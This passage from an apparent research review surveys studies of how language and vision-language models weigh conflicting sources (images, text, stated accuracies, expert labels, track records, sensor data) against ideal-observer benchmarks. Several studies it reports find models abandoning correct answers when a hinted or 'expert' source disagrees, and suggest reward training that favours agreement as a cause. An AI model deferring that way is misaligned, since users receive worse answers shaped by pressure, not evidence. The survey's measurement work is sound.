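Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had already separated a model's uncertainty about each cue from its general preference. They varied how hard it was to find the colour of a shape in a picture, and how hard it was to infer a different colour from the text. An easy text says that the square is blue, and a harder one says that it has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers, and calculated

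relative uncertainty = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

from the entropies for each cue alone. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this number rose. The point at which a model follows each cue half the time indicates its preference. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models, and below zero for the Qwen models, which followed the text only if it was clearly easier than the image. Near this point, the leading answer also tended to switch back and forth between the two cues as the input passed through the model's successive layers.

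This correctly explains why Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL despite a weaker preference for them, because the images were easier for it. But there is no ideal observer to define how much weight each source should get. The formula also uses only relative differences, so entropies of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same result as 1 and 0.5, although the model is almost certain of both answers in the first case.

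Basavaraj and Chandel tested the same additive observer as Barua and colleagues, but corrected the weights for noise in the single-cue log-odds. Noise in a predictor usually pulls its estimated weight towards zero. Barua and colleagues found weights that were nearly all below 1, and many rose when they fitted averages for each level of damage instead of individual questions. For example, GLM-4.6V-Flash's image weight for photographs rose from 0.77 to 1.08. Basavaraj and Chandel asked every question with the options in both orders and used the differences to estimate the noise. In a simulation with true weights of 0.7 and 1.6, ordinary regression gave average estimates of 0.45 and 1.20, and their corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64.

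Even after this correction, the four models tested had weights of 0.59 to 0.90 for images and 0.61 to 0.78 for text, so noise doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The ratio of text weight to image weight was 0.68 for InternVL3, 0.94 for Qwen2-VL, 1.23 for LLaVA-1.6 and 1.32 for a small LLaVA model. The two LLaVA models therefore favour text when they combine the evidence, so stronger text evidence can't be the whole explanation of text-following in every model.

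They also checked whether a model that repeats the text's answer is following the text or just favours that answer. They paired, say, a picture of a cat and a document that mentions a dog with a picture of a dog and a document that mentions a cat. A model that answers "dog" both times follows neither cue consistently. This happened in 28 to 41 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Misleading documents affect more than small open models. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 97 per cent of 500 questions correctly when the document was right, but only 60 per cent when it contradicted the image.

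*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) set images against the model's own expectations instead of text. One picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model expects a parrot. In tests of eleven open models, clearer images and weaker expectations both made the models more likely to report what the picture showed. The two effects were additive on the log-odds scale, with no detectable interaction. The effect of image clarity also appeared in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

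But together the two factors accounted for only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in individual decisions. They predicted decisions far less well than Barua and colleagues' method did, although the percentages aren't directly comparable with R². A likely reason is that Vankadaru and DuTell measured clarity by the amount of blur, and the same blur can destroy the crucial detail in one picture but not in another. Barua and colleagues instead measured how much evidence each model still got from each damaged picture.

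Resizing can also make models wrongly appear to ignore the reliability of images. Three of the eleven models shrink every image to a fixed size before processing it, which removes most of the blur. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, clarity seemed to have almost no effect on these models, with coefficients of 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01. When they blurred the pictures after resizing, the coefficients were 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33.

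### Comparing the three designs

The three main experiments would lead to different conclusions about the same fault. A model that reads images well but treats every sentence as completely reliable could do well on BayesBench, because the text describes the stimulus correctly and the only errors are the model's own. Barua and colleagues would find very strong text evidence and might also find weights close to 1, which would make the model look ideal by their standard. Xie and Alanwar would detect the fault, because they know how imprecise each sentence is. If the model always answered with the middle of the interval, its image weight would be zero at every level.

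Only the marker experiment can show that a model relies on text more than the stated facts justify. It does so for one artificial task, and the result depends on how one interprets an interval. BayesBench compares the model's answers with the truth but has no planned conflict between cues, so it is better suited to showing whether a second cue improves accuracy than to measuring how much weight the model gives each cue.

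Barua and colleagues' design works with ordinary questions, including those with no agreed measure of reliability, and it predicts behaviour in conditions that were not used in the fit. Researchers can use it to determine whether a model follows text because of the evidence or because of the weights, but not whether the evidence should have been so strong. The design also works with probabilities, so it can't distinguish a model that is uncertain between two answers from one that would pick each of them half the time. The exact copying that Xie and Alanwar found is visible only in individual answers.

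In all three experiments, models tended to rely less on a cue when it got worse, though not always by the right amount. The evidence comes mostly from small open models and from commercial models released in 2025, and the experimenters usually prevented the models from reasoning before answering. GPT-5 Mini's near-perfect reading of the written paths suggests that reasoning can greatly change how reliable a cue is for a model, and therefore the cue's ideal weight.

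## How stated accuracy and identity change a source's weight

In the experiments with images, a model had to judge how much weight to give a blurred picture. A prompt can instead state how often a source is right. The obvious test is to plot a dose-response curve, where the dose is the stated accuracy and the response is how far the source's report moves the log-odds of the answer it recommends. An ideal observer's curve crosses zero where the source does no better than chance, and is negative below that point. Guo and colleagues measured such a curve, but first tested sources whose accuracy the prompt did not state.

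### A professor, a friend and a dog

Their three models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B, are small open models that reason in writing before they answer. Each model answered 800 four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions, with and without a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". The researchers picked the hinted option regardless of whether it was right. They chose the questions so that the model's probability for the hinted option, before any hint, ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1.

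The dog's hint raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. The friend's hint had almost the same effect, and the professor's raised the log-odds by 3.86 and 3.42. A shift of 2.40 is correct under the rule for four options if the source is right 79 per cent of the time, and a shift of 3.86 is correct if it is right 94 per cent of the time. Giving the dog's hint some weight is defensible, since a user who writes that their dog prefers C has presumably picked C themselves. That might also explain why the friend and the dog had similar effects. But it doesn't explain why a user's guess on a professional exam should count as 79 per cent accurate.

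The average shift hardly depended on the probability the model gave the answer before the hint, at least between 10 and 90 per cent. Qwen's average shift for the dog's hint multiplies the odds by 11, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to 55 per cent and one of 50 per cent to 92 per cent. The hints also left the relative odds of the other three options nearly unchanged. Bayes' rule requires both results when a source's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, so the models' responses have roughly the right form, even if their size is wrong.

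Each source's effect varied a good deal from question to question, and it varied in much the same way for every source. If the dog had an unusually strong effect on a question, the friend usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 in the three models. Guo and colleagues could therefore predict one source's effect on a question from the effects of the other two, with between a quarter and about a third of the error they got from using only the source's average effect. An ideal observer who knew only a source's accuracy would shift by the same amount on every question. So some of what looks like trust in a source reflects how easily the model's answer to that question moves.

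### Nine declared accuracies

The dose-response curve comes from Qwen and Gemma, with 200 questions for each model and 200 answers per question at each stated accuracy. Each prompt included a prediction, such as D, from an independent predictor described as correct with a certain probability and otherwise choosing evenly among the three incorrect options. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds and the accuracy that would have justified each shift, calculated from the four-option rule.

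| Declared accuracy | Ideal shift | Qwen's shift | Accuracy that would justify it | Gemma's shift | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 71% | 1.72 | 65% |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 85% | 1.68 | 64% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 81% | 1.52 | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 83% | 1.59 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 86% | 1.61 | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 90% | 1.68 | 64% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 95% | 1.91 | 69% |
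| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 96% | 1.95 | 70% |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 96% | 2.10 | 73% |

As stated accuracy increases from 5 to 95 per cent, the ideal shift rises by 5.89. Qwen's rises by 1.46, about a quarter as much, and Gemma's by only 0.40. At 95 per cent Qwen's shift is almost exactly right, so testing only highly accurate sources could have made it look like an ideal observer. The measured shifts at 99 and 100 per cent are probably somewhat too low, because log-odds estimated from 200 answers can't exceed 6.0. That limit can't explain the positive shifts at the bottom of the table.

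A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time on four options does no better than chance, so its prediction should not change the model's probabilities. Yet the share of answers that followed it rose from 49 to 85 per cent in Qwen and from 49 to 72 per cent in Gemma. If a predictor is never right, its prediction of D rules D out, and an ideal observer would never choose D. But Qwen chose the predicted answer 79 per cent of the time and Gemma 73 per cent.

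Both models also moved slightly towards answers attributed to someone trying to mislead them, and explicit warnings not to trust a hint weakened its effect without removing it.

### Could the models reasonably doubt the description?

These are errors only if the model treats the prompt's description of the predictor as true. But doubt about the description would have to be very strong to explain them. At a declared accuracy of 1 per cent, Qwen treated the predictor as 85 per cent accurate. Even if a false description meant that the predictor was always right, Qwen would have to assign a probability of about 85 per cent to the description being false.

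The shape of the curve is a better test. Under Noor and Yang's theory, a fixed degree of doubt produces a straight line, with effective accuracy rising by at most one point for each point of declared accuracy. From a declared accuracy of 5 per cent upwards, Qwen's figures lie within two points of the line for an observer who gives the description a 17 per cent chance of being true and otherwise assumes that the predictor is right about 95 per cent of the time. But between 0 and 1 per cent, Qwen's implied accuracy jumps by 14 points, which is more than any fixed degree of doubt allows. Between 1 and 5 per cent it falls, and so does Gemma's. So doubt may account for part of Qwen's curve, but not all of it.

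The models can move away from a suggested answer. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A recommendation of C from a source that is always wrong also implies that the answer is not C, but the model has to infer this. The contrast suggests that the models fail to make that inference, but they may instead have discounted the strange description of the source, which the negated hint didn't include.

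It may not matter much to users which explanation is right, because telling Gemma that a source is right 5 per cent of the time, instead of 95, changes the source's influence very little.

### Training that rewards agreement

Guo and colleagues suggest that the excess influence could come from reward-based training, in which a model practises on questions and a reward makes some answers more likely. Suppose that choosing the hinted answer i earns a reward R, and that a penalty of strength β discourages the model from straying too far from its original behaviour. The best policy under this arrangement is

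new probability of answer j ∝ original probability of j × exp(R/β if j = i, and 1 otherwise)

where the factor for the other answers is 1, not exp(1). In other words, training adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer and leaves the relative odds of the others alone. If the reward is the same whoever gives the hint, a dog gains as much influence as a professor.

This compares the model before and after training, with the hint present both times. The experiments compare the trained model's answers with and without the hint. To connect the two, the researchers split the final effect of a hint into

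Δ = A + B − C

where A is the hint's effect before training, B is the change that training makes to the log-odds when the hint is present, and C is the change it makes when there is no hint. C need not be zero, because training on prompts with hints also alters the model's answers to prompts without them.

The researchers had no access to earlier versions of the three language models, so they tested the idea on a tiny transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It first learned 800 artificial four-option questions and two sources of hints. One source was right about 47.5 per cent of the time, which is worth a shift of 1, and the other was right only by chance. They then rewarded the network equally for following either source. Afterwards, the useless source had a substantial positive effect, though the better source still had a larger one. The average shift was again roughly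 constant over the middle range of probabilities.

The network at first learned the same shift for every artificial question, but the questions also came to differ in how easily hints moved them. Across questions, the two sources' effects had a correlation of 0.80. This fell to 0.32 when the researchers added C back, so much of the similarity came from the change in the answers without hints, which is part of both comparisons.

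This shows that the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism explains the language models' behaviour. The researchers built the equal reward into the experiment, and they chose to analyse the network after 5,000 training steps because its curves then resembled those of the language models. An equal reward also can't explain the shallow dose-response curves, because it would add about the same amount at every declared accuracy, which raises the curve without flattening it. The curves are shallow either because the models made little use of the stated percentage before this training, or because the training increased the influence of poor sources more than that of good ones. A developer with the intermediate versions of a model could measure A, B and C directly.

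### Tests on larger models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for any of the most capable models available in 2026. The closest is *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, which tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, as well as smaller models. Its prompts stated an adviser's accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent, on two-option questions about the latitude of cities. Its overweighting ratios suggest that the models' errors depended on both the stated accuracy and whether the advice opposed their first answer. However, the prompt described the adviser as another language model trained on exactly the same dataset, so a model could reasonably infer that the two tend to make the same mistakes. The experiment's ideal-observer calculation did not account for shared mistakes.

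One obstacle is that companies reveal less about their models' probabilities than they used to. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that, of four leading laboratories checked in July 2026, only OpenAI still returned token probabilities for its newest models, and only with reasoning switched off. Guo and colleagues' method doesn't need token probabilities, but testing the nine declared accuracies took 360,000 reasoned answers per model. Asking the model to state a probability, as Shao and colleagues did, would require far fewer answers, so the missing experiment is feasible.

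*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence on how newer models respond when the prompt describes reliability in words. Models answered yes-or-no questions and were then told that an expert assistant disagreed. The table shows how often they reversed their answers when the prompt mentioned the expert's good track record, added nothing, or added that the expert might be wrong.

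| Model | Expert with a track record | Expert | Expert who may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 15.2% | 13.6% | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.5 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Every model moves in the right direction, although several of the individual differences are too small to rule out chance. Because the prompt contains no numbers, we can't calculate whether any model moves far enough.

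### Experts and anonymous assistants

In their main experiment, Tang and Lin had five models answer 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt that was meant to settle the answer. A second assistant then gave the opposite answer without reasons. The prompt either called this assistant a specialist in the field or left it unnamed, which was the only intended difference.

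The expert label increased reversals by 6.9 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, about 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 2.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4, but reduced them by 1.9 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points. It did not clearly change Claude's accuracy, because the extra reversals corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the rate at which the model abandons right answers, and b the rate at which it abandons wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, abandoning a wrong answer always corrects it, so accuracy changes by

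(1 − a)b − ah

Accuracy therefore improves only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's starting accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it abandons and h is the share of right answers it abandons. A model that starts at 90 per cent must abandon wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones. In one version of the test, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8 per cent and abandoned 70.0 per cent of its wrong answers and 27.7 per cent of its right ones, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points. In the main experiment, expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

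The experiment shows the damage a false claim of expertise can do, even when the prompt contains the evidence needed to reject it. The losses don't by themselves show that the models overrate experts. A real expert would disagree mostly when the model was wrong, but the second assistant disagreed every time, so it was right only when the model had been wrong. An ideal observer that was 90 per cent sure of each answer and believed the expert was right 95 per cent of the time would switch on every question, and its accuracy in this experiment would fall from 90 to 10 per cent.

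The prompts in the main experiment also contained filler sentences, and the amount differed slightly between conditions. Tang and Lin therefore ran a test without filler, in which the expert and the anonymous assistant gave the same two-sentence argument. The expert label still added between 4.4 and 5.6 points to the reversal rates of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok-4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra), it added 2.0 points on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 3.3. The effect seems smaller in newer models, but Tang and Lin tested them separately and on fewer questions.

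### When a label carries information

A source's label, such as "professor", deserves some weight if sources of that kind are more accurate on that kind of question and the prompt contains no better information about their accuracy. If a model is told that a professor and a stranger are each right 70 per cent of the time and err in the same way, these labels should make no difference.

A label such as "expert" should influence an observer less as the source's track record grows. Suppose the observer starts out as though an expert had already given eight right answers and two wrong ones, and an unknown source one of each. Before seeing any record, it estimates their accuracy at 80 and 50 per cent. After each source gets seven out of eight answers right, the estimates are 83 and 80 per cent, and after 70 out of 80, both are about 87 per cent. Experimenters can use this pattern to test whether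 a model treats the label as a starting assumption or a permanent bonus.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how source labels affect models when there is no record of the sources' accuracy. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organization that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attributions changed the probability the models assigned to each answer. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender mattered little.

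This ranking is a sensible rough guide for official records, since a civil registry is probably right about them more often than a stranger. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking is perfect in every context, and point out that outside interests can capture institutions. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Preferring newspapers to individuals would have been wrong in that case.

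A source's real name can carry more information than its type, but models, including GPT-5, seem to make little use of that information. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then attributed a figure to one of 132 news outlets with known reliability ratings. The figure was either the true value or a third, half, double or triple that value. The size of the models' revisions correlated at only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the researchers compared two outlets on the same question, with the same degree of error in the figure, the models revised their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51 or 52 per cent of the time.

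An outlet's rating for news may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its figure for, say, the number of pupils per teacher in Angola, so the ideal difference could be small. It should still be larger than this if the ratings are at all informative. Study design may also partly explain the contrast with the clear preferences that Schuster and colleagues found. Their models saw two sources side by side and could choose between them only by their labels, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one outlet at a time.

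### Learning reliability from feedback

A system that consults the same sources repeatedly can do without labels if it sometimes finds out who was right. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, describe a memory that does this for a language model with six other models as advisers. After each checked answer, the memory records +1 if an adviser was right and −1 if it was wrong, and a Bayesian regression relates these scores to the adviser's identity, the type of question and the content of the answer. An adviser can therefore earn a good reputation in one subject and a bad one in another. The estimated chance that an adviser is right is

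p = Φ(μ/√(1 + v))

where μ is the predicted score, v is the uncertainty about that prediction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Every adviser starts at one half.

The system uses these estimates to reduce the central model's attention to the text of less reliable advisers, relative to the best one. It also uses them to estimate whether the model would do better answering without any advisers.

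To test the memory, the researchers replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder set of tasks, Qwen3-14B alone was right 66.5 per cent of the time. When all the advice was misleading, its accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent without the memory but was 68.6 per cent with it. Most of this protection came from letting the system answer alone. When it had to consult its advisers every time, adjusting attention raised accuracy only to 54.7 per cent, because the best of six bad advisers still kept its full influence. The memory produced clear gains after feedback on about 170 questions, fewer than 1 per cent of the total.

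The memory's estimates are poorly calibrated, however. When the advisers were almost never right, their estimated accuracy was still around 20 per cent. More feedback would not remove the error. If an adviser is wrong every time on similar questions, μ approaches −1 and v approaches 0, but the 1 under the square root remains, so p approaches Φ(−1), or 0.16. Similarly, the estimate for an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time approaches about 79 per cent. With Laplace's rule of succession, by contrast, an adviser's estimated accuracy would be about 1 per cent after 100 wrong answers in a row.

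The gap causes limited harm within Feng and colleagues' system, which mainly needs the estimates to show which adviser is better and whether to consult any of them. It would matter more to someone who used the estimates as accuracies in the log-odds rule. If an adviser that is always wrong on four-option questions is estimated to be 20 per cent accurate, the rule lowers the odds of its recommended answer by only a quarter, when it should rule that answer out.

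## Recognising the more reliable source and acting on it

When a source's good track record has little influence on a model's answer, the model may not have recognised which source has the better record, or it may have recognised this and not acted on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues tested these possibilities separately. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and asked 13 models 48 questions about each, with every question in a new conversation.

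In one scenario, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The prompt includes eight earlier reports from each source and the results of trusted checks on them. One source was right seven times and the other four times. The researchers ask which source was right more often and, separately, which location the evidence supports better. Then they swap the two sources' records, keep everything else the same, and ask both questions again.

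If A and B are the two locations, the swap effect is

P(model chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B when A's source has it)

in percentage points. It is 100 for a model that always sides with the better record and 0 for one whose choices stay the same. The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios and the eight models that nearly always recognised the better source.

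| Model | Recognises the better source | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Failure to recognise the better source can't explain the low figures. When the researchers kept only the scenarios in which a model had recognised it both times, the swap effects hardly changed. The effect for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, went from 33.0 to 33.1.

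Recognising the better source is an easy test, though. In 300 selected scenarios, Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct number of successes for both sources only 54.5 per cent of the time. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, it never answered that their records were equal, and GPT-5.4 did so only 4 per cent of the time. A model can therefore identify the better record without correctly judging the size of the difference, which the ideal weight depends on.

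### What a swap can show

The rule for track records gives the better source an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent and the other 50 per cent, so only the better source's report should count. If both locations were equally likely beforehand, the location the better source names has a probability of 0.8. After the swap, that same location has a probability of 0.2. An observer that picks the more likely location therefore switches every time, and would also do so if it treated the better source as 51 or 99.9 per cent accurate. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score is therefore consistent with giving the better source the right weight, too much weight or far too little.

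A low score is ambiguous too. Let g be the log-odds that a model gives to the better record, and b the log-odds of B from everything else in the prompt. The total is b + g when B's source has the better record and b − g when A's source has it, so the choice changes only if g is larger than the absolute value of b. A swap effect of zero therefore means that the records never outweighed the other considerations, though they may still have had some influence. Claude's 33 points may mean that the records outweighed them in about a third of the scenarios. Asking for probabilities would resolve the ambiguity, because the swap changes the log-odds by 2g, which should be 2 log 4, or about 2.8.

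In these scenarios, b is probably not zero even for an ideal observer. Each prompt contains a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00 and asks where it is at 14:00. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the binder hasn't moved starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the 10:00 location. A contrary report from the better source reduces these to 9 to 4, so this person gives the 10:00 location both times and has a swap effect of zero. The swap changes the answer only for someone who thinks the chance of a move is above 20 per cent. The reports also omit part of the binder's identification number. If there is an even chance that they concern another binder, and so are uninformative about this one, the better source's effective accuracy falls to 65 per cent and the chance of a move has to exceed 35 per cent.

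Zhang and colleagues therefore treat neither location as the correct answer. Qwen3.8-27B's zero and GPT-6 Sol's 100 could both be reasonable under different assumptions about how often binders move.

### Event time and text order

Paragraph order is a cleaner test, because an ideal observer ignores it when every event has a stated time. The researchers put the trusted record, which describes 10:00, either before or after the reports in the prompt. They independently varied whether the reports described 08:00 or 12:00. The 08:00 reports are out of date because they describe a time before the trusted record's.

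GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 99.8 points with the time of the event and by 0.2 points with the order of the text. The respective changes were 87.0 and 1.0 points for Kimi-K2.6, and 52.3 and 43.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B, which favoured whatever came last. Qwen3.5-27B responded far more to a report's place in the prompt than to whether the source had been right seven times or four. GPT-5.4 also favoured later text, but mainly when the reports were up to date. Order changed its choices by 26 points when they were up to date and by 2 points when they were out of date.

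An ordinary accuracy test would miss most of these differences. When the researchers added a trusted check of the binder's location at 14:00, all eight models in the table answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time.

Some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may come from a difference in settings. The open Qwen models answered with reasoning switched off, whereas the commercial models ran with their providers' own settings. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, which compares people and a range of models with optimal policies, reports that extended reasoning makes models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence.

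### Text against numbers

Along with a source's track record, other features of a prompt influence which source a model follows, including the form in which each source presents its evidence. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open models to predict whether a risk score between 0 and 1 would be above 0.5 a minute later. The models received a list of recent readings and a summary in words, which pointed to opposite answers. Given only the correct source, the models were generally very accurate.

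When nothing in the prompt indicated which source was right, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, and the Llama and Mistral models leaned towards the text. Gemma was the most balanced. Most models also favoured whichever source came last. Some of the larger Qwen3 models scored below 50 per cent when the text was right, but this shows a preference rather than a mistake. A model that always follows the numbers is wrong whenever the text is right, but without information about the sources, no model can average more than 50 per cent across the cases where the text is right and those where the numbers are.

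The models did much better when one source was more recent. They did less well when the sources covered the same period and one was either a summary with a note that it came from partially corrupted data or a list with half its readings missing. Carletti and colleagues conclude that models respond more consistently to recency than to explicit signs of unreliability.

The recency test is the less demanding of the two. In one example, the readings are high from 14:02 to 14:09, the summary describes low risk from 14:26 to 14:33, and the question is about 14:34. The risk may have fallen in between, so both sources can be right and the model only has to use the newer one.

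The missing readings pose a harder problem. In another example, the visible readings fall from 0.36 to 0.16, and the last was taken two minutes before the time in question. The summary describes high risk, and the benchmark counts "high" as correct. But the scores typically change by only about 0.05 a minute, so anyone who believes the visible readings should answer "low". Missing readings make the trend less certain without making the remaining ones wrong. The gaps could be a sign of a faulty sensor, but the prompt doesn't mention one, so a model that answers "low" may be reasoning well.

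The largest failures involved forecasts. The prompt gave either the readings or the summary, along with a forecast from an external tool that had analysed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong. The Qwen3 and Gemma models often had close to zero accuracy when the observations came before the forecast, and they did better when the order was reversed. Llama and Mistral were much less affected.

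A forecast based on the same observations can help only if the tool analyses them better than the model does, and here the observations alone were enough for a nearly perfect answer. The prompt didn't state the tool's accuracy, so the models that followed the forecast almost every time gave it too much weight, unless they had some other reason to think the tool extremely accurate. However, the tool was wrong every time, so the test overstates the harm that a usually reliable tool would do. Tang and Lin's experiment has a similar problem because its expert always disagreed.

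Qwen3-4B's answers also depended more on how the options were presented when the sources disagreed. Changing the order of the options, or which letter stood for "high", then altered its accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with only 1 point when it had a single source.

### Users against sensors

A model may also ignore a reliable source because it can't read it. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four open models sensor data that conflicted with a user's statement. For example, a smartwatch might record the movements of someone walking while the user claims to be sitting at a desk. The researchers made the sensors right in all 252 items and asked the models to choose among four answers.

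The sensor data in the activity items consisted of 14 measurements with labels such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X". The models followed the user 90 to 100 per cent of the time and the sensors at most 1.6 per cent. Increasing model size from 4 billion to 35 billion parameters made no difference.

Two of the models were close to ideal in following the user over the sensors, because they read the sensor data so poorly. With the sensor data alone, they answered correctly only 28.6 and 40.5 per cent of the time across the whole benchmark, when guessing would give 25 per cent. By the rule for four options, and assuming evenly spread errors, evidence that a model reads this badly should multiply the odds of an answer by only 1.2 to 2.0, while a statement from a user who is right 75 per cent of the time should multiply them by 9. The failure was in reading the data, although the name "authority inversion"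 suggests that the models trust users more than sensors.

Zhang, Qin and Chen largely agree. They attribute the result to the numerical format and argue that the models aren't judging the sensors' credibility. They found that the models followed sensors more often when the data were easier to understand, such as a resting heart rate shown next to the person's usual rate. On these health items, Qwen3-4B sided with the sensors 55 per cent of the time and with the user 15 per cent. The comparison is hard to interpret because the subject changed along with the format, and because at least three quarters of the time two of the models chose an answer that neither source supported.

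The researchers also tried to correct the problem inside the models. Their method weakens the effect of the prompt's evidence by moving the model's internal activity back towards its state without any evidence. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one set of activity items rose from 0 to 27.5 per cent, which is about chance level. The method made the model less likely to follow the user, but there is little sign that it helped the model use the sensor data.

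### Restating the facts and adding a rule

In the binder scenarios, by contrast, most of the larger models could read the track records, so Zhang and colleagues tried to make the models use them. They added material just before the final question and measured the swap effect again on all 500 scenarios. One addition restated in prose each source's track record, the quality of its current evidence, where its report came from and when the event took place. Another arranged the same facts as a ledger. A third followed the ledger with a general rule, which told the model to consider all four matters, not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as independent, and not to let the order of the text decide its answer.

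Adding any text might change the answers simply by making the prompt longer or separating the evidence from the question. To control for this, the researchers used a sham addition, which was about as long as the ledger but contained nothing relevant. The table shows the results for two models, with text-order effects given as absolute values.

| Added before the question | Swap effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Swap effect, Qwen3.6-27B | Text-order effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Text-order effect, Qwen3.6-27B |
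|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Sham | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The sham addition did not increase the use of track records, so the rise in the swap effect comes from the content of the other additions. But it removed more than half of the text-order effect, which suggests that much of that effect depended on which evidence came immediately before the question. Without the sham, the researchers could have mistaken this reduction for a benefit of restating the facts.

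Putting the facts in a ledger instead of prose had no clear effect on the use of track records. The rule had the largest effect, adding 39 points in one model and 47 in the other.

These results also help with the earlier uncertainty about how often binders move. Whatever an ideal observer assumes about that, it has already taken account of every fact in the prompt, so repeating those facts doesn't change its answer. Restating the facts did change Qwen3.5-27B's choices, so its answers with and without the restatement can't all be ideal. However, a restatement might hint at what the questioner considers important. That objection is stronger for the rule, which mentions past reliability first, and the models may simply have been following an instruction.

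Restating the facts may have helped partly because the models no longer had to count. In a separate test on 300 scenarios, the researchers added only the number of times each source had been right. The swap effect rose from 0.3 to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B. It stayed at exactly zero in Qwen3.8-27B, so difficulty with counting can't explain why that model didn't use the records.

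The additions don't work for every model. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never had a swap effect above 0.6 points, even with the rule. The rule did, however, make it respond more to whether two reports came from separate evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rule reduced the influence of event time by 12 points, even though it included an instruction to consider event time.

The researchers didn't test the rule without the ledger, so whether it works alone is unknown. They also used only one pair of records in the swap, seven out of eight and four out of eight. A rule that makes a model use track records could also make it rely too much on weak ones. To check, an experimenter could also give one source a record of five out of eight, which gives an estimated reliability of 60 per cent. Under the rule, this record should move the model's stated log-odds by 0.41, compared with 1.39 for seven out of eight.

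### Training on an ideal observer's answers

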